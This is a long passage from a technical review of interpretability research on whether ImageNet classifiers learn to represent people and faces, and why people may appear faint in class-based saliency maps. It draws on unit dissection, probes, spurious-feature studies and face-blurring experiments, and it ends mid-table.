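*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that displays the response of every unit while a network processes live webcam video. The network was nearly identical to AlexNet and was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Unit 151, one of 256 units in the fifth and last convolutional layer, responded to faces even when the pose, lighting or distance changed. The nine training pictures that activated it most all showed human faces, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions. Other units in the layer responded to shoulders and to text.

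None of the 1,000 classes is "face". Yosinski and colleagues propose that faces are "useful partial information" for a later classification decision. A unit that responds to lions and cats could help with animal classes, but this one responded most strongly to people, so it is unlikely to be only an animal detector that people set off by accident.

The nine pictures that activate a unit most strongly do not show everything it responds to. For unit 2 in the same layer, all nine showed dogs, but the unit also responded to flowers on a blanket. Unit 151 may also respond to things that its top nine pictures do not show.

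When a person sat in front of the webcam with no ImageNet object in view, no class received a high probability, as expected. But the probabilities varied a lot with tiny changes in the picture, including camera noise. The two layers just before the output were similarly unstable, while the face unit, in an earlier layer, was steady. Yosinski and colleagues report this as an observation, without measurements. If it holds generally, a photograph of a person alone is a poor input for LICNN, because noise could change the five highest-scoring classes and therefore the top-5 map.

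Other networks also have units like unit 151. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a short description of each unit from the image regions that activate it most. The researchers ran it on a subset of the units in 12 ImageNet classifiers, then inspected by hand the units whose descriptions mentioned a face, head, nose, eyes or mouth. They found 213 units selective for human faces, or about 18 per network. Networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces still had 142. The search would have missed face units that MILAN described incorrectly, and it did not cover units for clothes, limbs or people seen from behind.

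### People are learned where they help

A year before the CAM paper, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without object labels.

To find out what each unit responded to, Zhou and colleagues showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated it most. The workers named the common theme and marked the regions that did not fit it. The researchers counted a unit as having a clear meaning if more than 75% of its regions fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold.

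In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, nine units were selective for people. They responded to people of different sizes or to people doing different things. Units in the same layer of the ImageNet network tended to follow the dataset's classes, many of which are animals. Fifteen were selective for dogs, and several more for dogs' bodies and legs.

Zhou and colleagues then used 8,220 photographs in which every object was labelled to test two possible reasons why the scene network had learned some objects and not others. The first was that it learned the most common objects. The correlation between how often an object appeared and how many units detected it was 0.54. The second was that it learned the objects most useful for telling scenes apart. To measure this, the researchers found the object that best identified each kind of scene, then counted how many kinds of scene each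 object was best for. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units that detected the object.

Both sides of the dispute can use this result. It contradicts the idea that a network needs a "person" label to learn people, since the scene network had nine units for them and was trained without object labels. It also supports Marcinek's suspicion that the label set matters, because Zhou and colleagues conclude that "only informative objects for specific scene recognition tasks will emerge". Detecting people may help a network a lot in telling an office from an auditorium, but very little in telling a husky from a malamute. But the correlations come from the scene network, so applying them to ImageNet's classes is an extrapolation.

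In a later experiment, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, trained a scene network further on ImageNet and tracked how single units changed. One unit that had matched hair soon came to match dogs, and several others also became dog detectors. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 135 kept their original meaning. Zhou and colleagues do not report what happened to units for people in particular, but the hair unit shows that training on ImageNet's classes can redirect a unit that was partly associated with people.

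### Matching units to heads

Asking workers to name each unit is slow, and the answer depends on a small selection of pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a measurement. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a revised version of the measurement to a VGG16 trained on 365 kinds of scene.

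The revised method enlarges a unit's response map to the size of the picture and marks the positions where the response is in the top 1% of all its responses, across all pictures. A separate segmentation program, which outlines objects and their parts, marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears. The score for unit $u$ and concept $c$ is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{|A_u \cap B_c|}{|A_u \cup B_c|}$$

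Here $A_u$ is the set of positions marked for the unit and $B_c$ is the set marked for the concept, across all the test pictures. If a unit marks 100 positions, heads cover 80, and 30 positions are in both sets, the score is 30/150, or 20%. Each unit gets the label of its best-scoring concept, and a score above 4% counts as a match.

The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. More than one unit matched "head", and an illustration shows a unit marking the heads of all the people in a picture. The scene labels do not include "head" or "person", so this agrees with the earlier finding of nine people units in a scene network. The MILAN count is more relevant to ImageNet networks, since both of these findings come from scene networks.

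A 4% threshold sounds very low. In the example above, an overlap of only 7 positions would meet it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticises the original version for not explaining this threshold, and notes that even the best units it displayed matched their concepts by only about 30%.

The scores are better than they look, because the method fixes the size of the unit's region. If the unit marks 1% of all positions and a concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 20%, even when every marked position is on the concept. If both covered 1% and overlapped only by chance, the score would be about 0.5%, so 4% is well above chance. This limit also makes small things such as heads easier to match than whole people, so a network may appear to have fewer person units than it does.

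### Whether a matched unit does anything

Freiesleben's more important objection is that a match does not establish a unit's function. He holds that a unit represents a concept only if it responds when the concept is present, and if removing or changing the unit removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. A match tests only the first condition, so a unit could pass by marking every head in a picture even if it had no effect on any class score.

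Bau and colleagues tested the effect of units on the predictions by setting their outputs to zero without retraining the network. For each kind of scene, they measured how well the network could still tell it from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units by how much removing each one alone lowered this accuracy, then removed them in groups. The results for "ski resort" were:

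| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not stated |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 made the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts but hardly affected its overall accuracy. Removing each scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0% across all 365 scenes.

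This answers part of the objection. Freiesleben relied on an earlier removal experiment in which accuracy on a class fell by only about 8% on average, and the newer effects are much larger. But Bau and colleagues chose the units for their importance to a scene and looked up which concepts they matched afterwards. The test shows that a unit matching snow matters for recognizing ski resorts. To show that it works as a snow detector, they would have needed to remove all the snow units and check that accuracy fell only on snowy scenes.

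The text experiment in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* comes closer, because the researchers chose units by their concept. They trained a network on pictures from ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half of them. Accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random, usually wrong names, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. MILAN identified 300 units as responding to text, and removing 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. Applying the same procedure to units regardless of their descriptions gained less than one point, so the text units were doing what their descriptions suggested.

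Neither experiment removed units for people. Pictures of ski resorts often include skiers, but none of the four most important units for recognising ski resorts matched people. A network can evidently recognise a scene mainly from other things, even when people are common in it, so a person unit might not matter much.

An ImageNet classifier has no "person" output, so researchers cannot test its face units by removing them and checking whether that output gets worse. They could instead measure the effect on classes such as "baseball player", which would show whether the original classifier uses information about people. They could also train a new output for people and then remove the units, which would show whether these particular units carry that information.

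### Reading faces from frozen features

Counting the units that match a concept can also miss information that a network spreads across many units. Zhou and colleagues showed this by rotating the features of a scene network, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it and keep the network's predictions exactly the same.

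A case with two units shows why. Suppose one has the response $p$ to people and the other the response $g$ to grass. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

$$r_1 = \frac{p+g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{p-g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Neither new unit responds only to people, but $(r_1+r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals $p$. A linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of the features, would detect people equally well before and after the rotation.

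In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on ImageNet-1k, froze every layer except the last fully connected one, and retrained that layer to sort pictures into faces and objects. This layer computes only weighted sums of the features that reach it. They trained it on 12,880 pictures with faces and 12,658 of objects. All five networks were more than 97% accurate on about 6,400 new pictures.

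The faces and the objects came from different collections of photographs, but further tests suggest that the layer probably learned more than the differences between those collections. The networks gave "face" an average probability of only 5% to 7% on objects from a third collection, compared with 13% to 20% on photographs of objects that look like faces. Turning real faces upside down lowered the networks' performance by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, but turning objects upside down did not. An upside-down face has the same skin colour as an upright one, so the features must contain some information about how the parts of a face are arranged.

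In another experiment, the researchers retrained the last layer to recognise 1,000 different people. Accuracy averaged 34%, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so the network must have kept some information that its original labels did not require.

The VGG16 result is the most relevant to the original dispute. The network's weights came from PyTorch's library, as did those in Marcinek's reproduction of LICNN. It was among the networks with more than 97% accuracy on faces, and it recognised the right person 26% of the time. VGG16 has a single path from the picture to the output, so any information about faces in its last layers must pass through the convolutional layers that LICNN uses. A network of this kind does not "just ignore people", at least when their faces are clearly visible. But the probe classifies whole pictures, many centred on faces, and does not show that the network would detect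 a small or turned-away figure beside a dog.

Zhao and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their networks were never trained on visible human faces because ImageNet's maintainers had blurred them. This is probably wrong, because *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* took weights from the same PyTorch library that Zhao and colleagues used, and presented them as examples of training on ordinary, unblurred ImageNet. Whether the faces were blurred matters for a theory of how face recognition arises, but much less here, because the networks in the saliency dispute were also trained on images of people without a label for them.

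In a second experiment with tighter control over the training pictures, eight assistants removed the people from Caltech-256, a smaller collection of objects, and the researchers trained new networks on the remaining pictures. With a retrained last layer, these networks could also sort faces from objects, and they averaged 20% on the 1,000 people. Some of the information a probe uses must therefore come from patterns shared with other objects, much as Cao and colleagues argued. However, the new networks separated faces from objects more crudely, giving ordinary objects from a new collection an average "face" probability between 11% and 41%, depending on the network and on whether its training pictures included animals. The smaller training set may explain some of the difference.

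The study also reports that 10% to 20% of the units feeding the last layer had responses correlated with correct recognition of faces. It attributes these units to the retraining, but the researchers had frozen all the layers that produce those responses, so the units must have responded this way beforehand. The share is also less impressive because about 5% of units would pass the correlation test by chance.

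Probe results for whole people are much harder to find than for faces. Bau and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features to recognise 40 human actions, and features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 did better than those from any other network they tested, including networks trained on scenes. But every picture in such a task shows a person, so the classifier can tell the actions apart without detecting the person. It may mostly use the objects involved, such as the toothbrush that CAM highlighted for "brushing teeth".

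### Readable information that a class score may not use

A successful probe does not show whether the original classifier uses the information, because the probe learns its own weights for the features. In the golden retriever example, a probe could detect the person perfectly from the person unit, even though that unit hardly affects the score for "golden retriever".

Freiesleben describes a method by Kim and colleagues that tests whether a concept can be read from a network's features and whether the network uses it. The method trains a linear classifier on those features to separate pictures that show the concept from pictures that do not. This defines a direction in the features, and the method then measures whether moving them in that direction changes the network's predictions. Applied to an Inception network, another ImageNet classifier, it found that information about people was both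 readable and in use for the apron class, because the network associated aprons with women and relied on gender to recognise them. However, if the pictures of women also differed from the others in clothing or background, the direction would partly represent those differences.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead searches a layer for recurring patterns without being given their names. It takes the responses of all units at one position of a picture, as a list $x$, and tries to rebuild the list from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns:

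$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)+a\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\top}z + b$$

Each number in $z$ is the strength of one pattern, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the dictionary $W$ and the constants $a$ and $b$ to bring the rebuilt list $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. If a network spreads its response to people over many units, a single dictionary entry could represent that response.

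Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied this method to the middle layers of an ImageNet classifier, using 16 times as many patterns as units, with 32 patterns active at a time. He reports patterns for animals facing left or right, animal faces, fluffy white dogs, dogs' legs, and colours, but none for people.

This fits the earlier finding that an ImageNet network's units tend to follow its animal classes, but it is weak evidence that patterns for people are missing. Bozoukov was studying whether parallel branches of the network specialise in different things, and he gives examples of the patterns he found, not a full list. He also trained the autoencoders on only the ten positions in each picture with the strongest overall responses, to save computation on backgrounds. If dogs produced stronger responses than the people beside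 them, the autoencoders might rarely have been trained on the people's positions.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids that bias by taking positions at random. But it studies CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. Finding a pattern for people in either model would not show whether a classifier learns one from ImageNet's labels. To answer that, researchers would need to build a full catalogue of the patterns in a classifier such as VGG16, using randomly chosen positions, and count the patterns that respond to people.

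## Do unlabelled people and objects appear when they help to predict a label?

An unlabelled object can stand out in a saliency map if the classifier uses it as a clue to a label. Training can lead a classifier to do this merely because the object often appears beside the labelled one. Researchers call such a clue a spurious feature. A person could show up in the same way if people are a clue to one of the classes.

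### Arms, rails and bird feeders

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, used a classifier to generate pictures of its own classes. They started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the classifier's output for one class, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" included muscular arms attached to the dumbbells. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the network may never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The arms presumably raised the "dumbbell" output, since the pixels were changed to increase it. However, these four generated pictures do not show what a heat map of a real photograph would mark.

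Heat maps do mark accompanying objects in weakly supervised segmentation, where a program learns to outline objects from image labels alone, usually with CAM maps as a first draft. In *Railroad is not a Train*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe a well-known fault of these drafts, in which the map for "train" also covers the rails and the map for "boat" also covers the water. Neither rails nor water is among the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, one of the datasets they used. Rails appear in most photographs of trains and few others, so the image labels give a network almost no evidence that the rails are not part of the train.

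One of Lee and colleagues' pictures shows the reverse of Marcinek's case. A salient object detector missed some small people near a train, and the researchers recovered them by adding class maps from a network that had a "person" class.

A highlighted object is not always one that the network uses, as Clark and colleagues' watermarks showed. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore tested whether an accompanying object can produce the class prediction by itself. For each class, they first collected the units' contributions to its score over all its training pictures. Principal component analysis then found combinations of units whose contributions vary together. The class score is a sum over these components:

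$$S_c(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{c}(x)$$

Here $\alpha_l^{c}(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds to the score of class $c$ for picture $x$. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a researcher inspected ten components. For each component, the researcher looked at the five training pictures in which it was strongest, Grad-CAM maps for the component, and a picture generated to maximise it. The researcher marked a component as spurious if all of these pointed mainly to something other than the class object. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

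One of them, for "hummingbird", responds to bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of the class's training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. When Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, four ImageNet classifiers still predicted "hummingbird". They made the same prediction for bees on a feeder, even though ImageNet-1k has a class for bees. It has no class for bird feeders, so an unlabelled object can determine the prediction on its own.

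Ordinary Grad-CAM maps, made for a whole class, can mark feeders too. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) had workers outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures, grouped into ten classes. The researchers then looked at the pictures where the map and the object matched worst. In these, the maps for ships marked water and coasts, and the maps for birds marked branches and feeders.

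Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its background and measured the effect on the prediction. For ships, noise in the background often harmed the prediction more than noise on the ship, so the networks were using the surroundings. The saliency maps poorly indicated how much each network relied on the background, because the maps' average overlap with the object was similar across models whose sensitivity to the background differed widely.

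These cases show that an object can show up in a saliency map even if it has no class of its own. They also suggest that unlabelled objects are more likely to show up when they occur with few classes. A feeder can help to predict the hummingbird label without being in most hummingbird pictures, because feeders of this kind occur only with hummingbirds in the training set. People are much more common than feeders, but they occur with far more classes.

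### Which classes come with faces

For their study of face blurring, Yang and colleagues ran a commercial face detector on all 1,431,093 pictures in ImageNet-1k and paid online workers to correct its boxes. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of the total. The corrected boxes are fairly reliable. In 20 classes chosen because the detector was likely to do badly on them, the boxes averaged 1.25 false faces and 0.95 missed faces per 50 pictures.

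The share of pictures with a face depends heavily on the kind of object:

| Group of classes | Classes | Pictures with a face |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 49 | 58.9% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 47.6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 44 | 35.3% |
| Insects | 27 | 1.8% |
| Birds | 59 | 1.7% |

In 216 classes, more than a quarter of the pictures contain a face, and in 106 of these, more than half do.

These shares give a rough idea of how useful a face is as a clue. With softmax, the difference between two class scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that, once the class is known, the presence of a face is independent of everything else in the picture. Then seeing a face should shift the difference between a typical clothing class and a typical bird class by

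$$\ln\frac{0.589}{0.017} \approx 3.5$$

in favour of clothing, which multiplies the odds by about 35. Between clothing and musical instruments, the shift is only $\ln(0.589/0.476) \approx 0.2$. Between two garments that appear with faces equally often, it is zero.

A face is a strong clue for telling a bow tie from a bird, but feathers are enough to separate the two. A network is more likely to confuse a bow tie with a suit, and a face is only a weak clue for telling those apart. Because training corrects mistakes, the labels may do little to strengthen the link between faces and any particular garment.

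### Training with blurred faces

Yang and colleagues then tested how much obscuring faces reduces networks' accuracy. They trained 15 networks, including VGG16, three times each on the original pictures and three times each on pictures with blurred faces, and tested each network on the same kind of pictures it was trained on. Blurring lowered top-5 accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, from about 89%. Covering the faces with grey rectangles lowered it by 0.7 points.

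A few classes lost much more:

| Class | Share of the object's box covered by faces | Drop in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica | 29.1% | 8.93 points |
| Mask | 24.8% | 8.71 points |
| Snorkel | 30.5% | 6.00 points |

Across all classes, the drop had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of the object that faces cover. The drops could come entirely from damage to the labelled object, because blurring a face also blurs the harmonica at its mouth and may almost completely erase a mask. The correlation therefore does not show that networks recognise a harmonica partly by the face behind it.

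The study's Grad-CAM examples have the same problem. On the original pictures of a mask and a harmonica, a ResNet-152 classified the object correctly and the maps located it. On the blurred versions, the network misclassified both and the maps marked the wrong region. The network therefore needed something in the blurred area, but the examples don't show whether it needed the face. Since faces cover more than a quarter of a typical harmonica's box, even a perfect map of the harmonica would tend to include part of a face.

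Accuracy on a single class can also change for reasons unrelated to faces. After blurring, the networks' top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for "Eskimo dog" and rose by 16.9 points for "Siberian husky", although most pictures in both classes contain no human face. The two breeds look so alike that the networks choose between them almost arbitrarily, and top-5 accuracy for each changed by at most 0.4 points.

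Retraining lets a network find other clues, so it may hide how much an ordinary network relies on faces. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues also took networks from PyTorch's library that were already trained on the original pictures and tested them on blurred ones. The top-5 accuracy of VGG16, the network in Marcinek's reproduction, fell from 90.4% to 89.7%.

Pictures without faces are identical in both versions, so the whole loss comes from the pictures with faces. If these make up 17% of the test set, VGG16 lost about 0.7/0.17, or roughly 4 points, on them. Some of that loss will again be due to damaged objects, and some to the unfamiliar blur. So for most classes, a clear face has little effect on the answer, even in a network whose features contain much information about faces.

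### Bodies and people facing away

Blurring faces changes an image much less than removing people does. Yang and colleagues asked the workers to cover the mouth, nose, eyes, forehead and cheeks. Torsos, arms and hands mostly stayed sharp, as did anyone facing away from the camera, so a network that recognises "rugby ball" partly from the player's body would lose very little. The blur may even help such a network, because a smudge or grey rectangle above the shoulders still marks where a head is, and a retrained network can learn to use that.

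The results on other tasks leave the same gap. Yang and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50 from each version of ImageNet to detect objects in PASCAL VOC. Average precision for "person" was 84.4 after initial training on original faces, 84.8 on blurred faces and 84.5 on faces covered by grey rectangles. These differences are within the variation between runs.

This means that a network doesn't need to see clear faces in ImageNet to learn to detect people later. It could have learned about people from the bodies, which were in all three versions, or from the further training, which supplied thousands of pictures with people marked in them. The result therefore doesn't show how much ImageNet training teaches a network about people.

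Yang and colleagues tested a task about faces themselves by training networks further on 5,000 portraits to recognise attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. Blurring faces in the earlier training images lowered AlexNet's score from 55.5 to 50.7 but made little difference to VGG13, which scored 58.4 with original faces and 59.0 with blurred ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn most of what they need about faces during the further training. Erasing whole people from the test pictures and filling the gaps with plausible background would test more directly whether an ImageNet classifier uses the people.

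### Fingers, legs and babies

Catalogues of spurious features provide some evidence about bodies. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used a ResNet-50 made resistant to tiny adversarial changes, because the units of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units that contributed most to the class score on average. Online workers looked at heat maps of what each unit responded to and decided whether that feature was part of the labelled object, a separate object or the background.

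The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be separate objects or background, and 93 classes had at least one of these. The paper's leading example is fingers in the class "band aid", for which it shows two spurious features. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the areas that each feature marked, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on the 65 pictures in which that feature was strongest fell by 42 points for one feature and 43 for the other. The network was evidently using those areas, even though ImageNet-1k has no class for fingers or hands.

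The workers were also told in their instructions that legs are not part of a "maillot", a tight-fitting garment, and that a baby is not part of a "bassinet", a baby's bed. For "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", the workers judged all five features to be spurious. Both objects are usually photographed on a person, so some of these features may well be parts of people.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the catalogue to all 1,000 classes. Of 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. These totals do not show how many features are people, because the workers sorted them only into objects and background. They are not a count of unlabelled things either, since one feature that probably responds to mountains is spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but a proper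 part of "valley" and "volcano".

The catalogue could also miss some of the ways classifiers use people to predict labels. Singla and Feizi warn that heat maps may not reveal clues that have no particular location, such as gender and race. The earlier finding that an Inception network recognised aprons partly through gender might be such a case.

To test how much the surroundings matter overall, Singla and colleagues took pictures with strong examples of the features in the larger catalogue and added noise either to the object's own features or to everything else. VGG19's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 79.7% with noise on the surroundings and to 42.2% with noise on the object. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 84.5% and 57.6%, respectively. On average, these networks depend mainly on the object, but individual classes can differ sharply. For "drake", a male duck, noise on either of two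 areas of the surroundings, such as the water, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise on any of the bird's own features lowered it by less than 5.

### Measurements from 2025

Newer kinds of models still rely on accompanying objects. *SpurLens* (2025) tested how often five multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, recognised an object with and without something that often appears alongside it. LLaVA 1.6 did 18.0 points better at recognising a tench, a freshwater fish, when a fishing rod was present. GPT-4o-mini did 5.3 points better at recognising a tench when reeds were present, and 17.3 points better at recognising an American alligator when water was present.

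These gaps are probably overestimates. The study tried 32 possible companions for each class, some of which would look helpful by chance, and its table lists only the one with the largest gap. All five models are also old. Still, the result shows that a model can use a companion as a clue to something else even when its vocabulary includes a word for that companion, as these models' vocabularies do for "fishing rod" and "water".

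For classifiers with a fixed label set, *Corner Cases* (2025) finds that the background tends to contain stronger spurious clues when the labelled object is smaller or further from the centre of the picture. ImageNet favours large objects near the centre. The finding could matter for people, because many of the things they wear or hold are small. A classifier may rely more on the person near the object to recognise a harmonica than to recognise a sofa.

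### What a map of a person should show

These results suggest that a top-5 map of a photograph of a person should mark the garments and accessories. ImageNet-1k has 49 clothing classes, and the person's shirt, tie or sunglasses may well supply several of the classifier's five highest-scoring classes. The face should be fainter, because it does little to raise one garment's score above another's. Hands should be more visible when they hold an object that has its own class, as with the dumbbells. A bystander in a picture of a bird should be faintest, because faces are so rare in bird pictures that they may lower the score of every bird class.

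The coarse grid of the last convolutional layer makes this harder to check. With 14 by 14 positions on a picture 224 pixels wide, each position is 16 pixels wide. A face 50 pixels wide spans about three positions, so a map for "sunglasses" will spread over much of it. In LICNN's maps, brightness comes from all units, so a face unit could also brighten the area around the sunglasses without contributing to any of the five classes.

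A fair test would use large faces and compare the map's average value on the face with its average value on the clothing. Much of the data already exists, since Yang and colleagues have annotated the faces in ImageNet, and ImageNet has boxes for many of the labelled garments. If faces were as bright as shirts and ties, the missing "person" class would be a poor explanation for Marcinek's example. Consistently darker faces, even in large portraits, would support that explanation, but only for people whose clothes the classifier can name.

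## Does changing the labels or the training bring people back into the map?

If the missing "person" class keeps people out of the map, a network that has learned to name people should produce maps that show them. Researchers have trained networks with a "person" class, with several labels per picture, with captions, or with no labels, but for other purposes. They usually changed the pictures, the architecture or the training loss at the same time, so the labels may not be the reason for a better map.

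### Classifiers with a "person" class

The PASCAL VOC and COCO datasets both label people, so a classifier trained on either computes a "person" score. Any class-based method can turn that score into a map, as LICNN presumably did in the pointing game. In an example from *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps* (2016), a roughly cropped patch around a person received a high "person" score, and patches around a chair and a television also received high scores for their own classes.

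Few papers report how well such maps cover people, because most give only an average over all categories. *Fully Using Classifiers for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Modified Cues* (2019) reports a separate figure for people, but it measures segmentation networks that learned from a classifier's output, not the classifier's own maps. On the VOC 2012 validation images, its two networks outlined people with an intersection over union (IoU) of 56.1% and 64.1%. They did better on cars (70.2% and 69.0%) and worse on boats (43.5% and 19.2%). So people were not unusually hard to outline once they had a label, although the segmentation networks may have corrected some faults in the maps they learned from.

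These classifiers differ from Marcinek's in more than the label. *Exploiting Saliency for Object Segmentation from Image Level Labels* (Oh et al., 2017) describes a typical recipe, which starts with a network trained on ImageNet and trains it further on 10,582 VOC pictures. The units that respond to people could have formed at either stage. If they formed during the ImageNet stage, training with the new label only supplies the weights that connect them to an output. VOC pictures also have several labels each, so many people who would be unlabelled bystanders in ImageNet are labelled in VOC.

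Labelling a category does not guarantee a good map of it either. Oh and colleagues trained four classifiers with different architectures on the same 20 categories. One recognised the categories best, with a mean average precision of 92.7% compared with 87.0% to 88.0% for the others, but it produced the worst maps. Its maps scored 57.7% on a measure that averages precision on objects and on background, while the other three classifiers' maps scored 76.5% to 80.8%. Oh and colleagues attribute the poor maps to the classifier's dilated convolutions, which are filters with gaps between the positions they cover.

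### More labels from the same list

Another way to change what a network learns is to label more of the objects in each picture. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) did this for the validation set and called the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels". According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a picture kept its original label if six networks all agreed with it, and five people reviewed each of the other pictures. New validation labels change a network's measured accuracy, but not the network itself or the maps made from it.

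Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) relabelled the training set instead, in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, and called the result ReLabel. They wanted to fix a problem with random cropping, which most training programs use to vary the pictures. A crop from a picture labelled "ox" may contain only a barn but still have the label "ox". About 8% of random crops do not overlap the labelled object at all.

To make the new labels, Yun and colleagues used a stronger classifier, trained on 300 million other pictures and then adapted to ImageNet's classes. They removed the step that pools its responses over the whole picture, which left scores for all 1,000 classes at each position of a 15-by-15 grid. For each random crop, they averaged the scores inside the crop and applied softmax. The target $t_c$ in the cross-entropy loss is then a set of fractions, such as 0.6 for "ox" and 0.3 for "barn", instead of 1 for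 one class and 0 for the rest.

This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 77.5% to 78.9%. Training on a single label per picture from the same strong classifier gave no improvement, so the gain came from having several labels and knowing where they apply. But the fractions still have to sum to one over the same 1,000 classes. If a farmer stands beside the ox, the label for that part of the picture can be "cowboy hat" or "ox", but not "person".

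ReLabel could even make the farmer fainter in the map for "ox". With the original labels, a crop that shows only the farmer is labelled "ox", so training raises the weight between a unit that responds to people and that class. With the new labels, the same crop might be labelled "cowboy hat", and the farmer would then show up more in the map for that class and less in the map for "ox". This is still a prediction, because Yun and colleagues evaluated their networks on classification, object detection and robustness, and comparisons of saliency maps before and after relabelling are hard to find.

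Volkov and colleagues also kept to the 1,000 classes in their relabelling. Their annotators received suggestions from OWLv2, a detector that can search a picture for anything a user names, but its only prompts were the class names, so it was not set up to suggest people.

### A foreground learned without people

A network might not need a label for people if it learned what foreground objects look like in general. Oh and colleagues tested something close to this by training a network only to separate foreground from background. Their training pictures came from MSRA, a dataset in which people had drawn a box around the main object. A standard segmentation program turned each box into a rough outline. Oh and colleagues removed all pictures of people and of PASCAL's other categories, which left 11,041 of about 25,000 pictures for training.

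On the VOC 2012 validation images, only about 20% of the foregrounds had an IoU above 0.6 with the correct outlines. In one image, the model marked a shirt but not the person wearing it. In another, it outlined a cyclist and a bicycle well, but as a single object.

The shirt result is what we would expect if the model had learned about clothes but not people. However, Oh and colleagues did not train a second model with people included, so removing people may not be the cause. General saliency maps also fail on objects other than people. *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) shows one that marks a banner but not the bus. The 20% figure covers all of PASCAL's categories and counts a prominent object as an error if PASCAL has no category for it.

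Even these rough foregrounds helped when combined with class maps. A classifier's map typically covers only the most distinctive part of an object, and the general foreground can supply the rest. Segmentation networks trained on the class maps alone reached an average IoU of 38.7%, and those trained on the combination reached 51.2%. But a class map is still needed to identify the object in the foreground, and identifying people again requires a "person" class.

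### Training without labels

Removing the labels altogether should help if labels teach a network to discard whatever they do not name. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained vision transformers on ImageNet's pictures without the labels, using a method called DINO. Two copies of a network, the student and the teacher, receive different crops of the same picture. The student learns to match the teacher's output:

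$$L = -\sum_k P^{\text{teacher}}_k(x)\,\log P^{\text{student}}_k(x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two crops, and $k$ indexes outputs that have no names. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier with the teacher's output in place of the label. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. If one crop shows a woman and her husky and another shows only the woman, the student has to produce a similar output for both, so the woman is as useful a clue as the dog.

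A vision transformer's summary of the whole picture draws on some patches more than others, and the weights it gives them, called attention, form a map that does not depend on a class. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60% of the attention in the last layer and compared them with the outlines in VOC 2012:

| Patch size | Random weights | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
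| 16 pixels | 22.0% | 27.3% | 45.9% |
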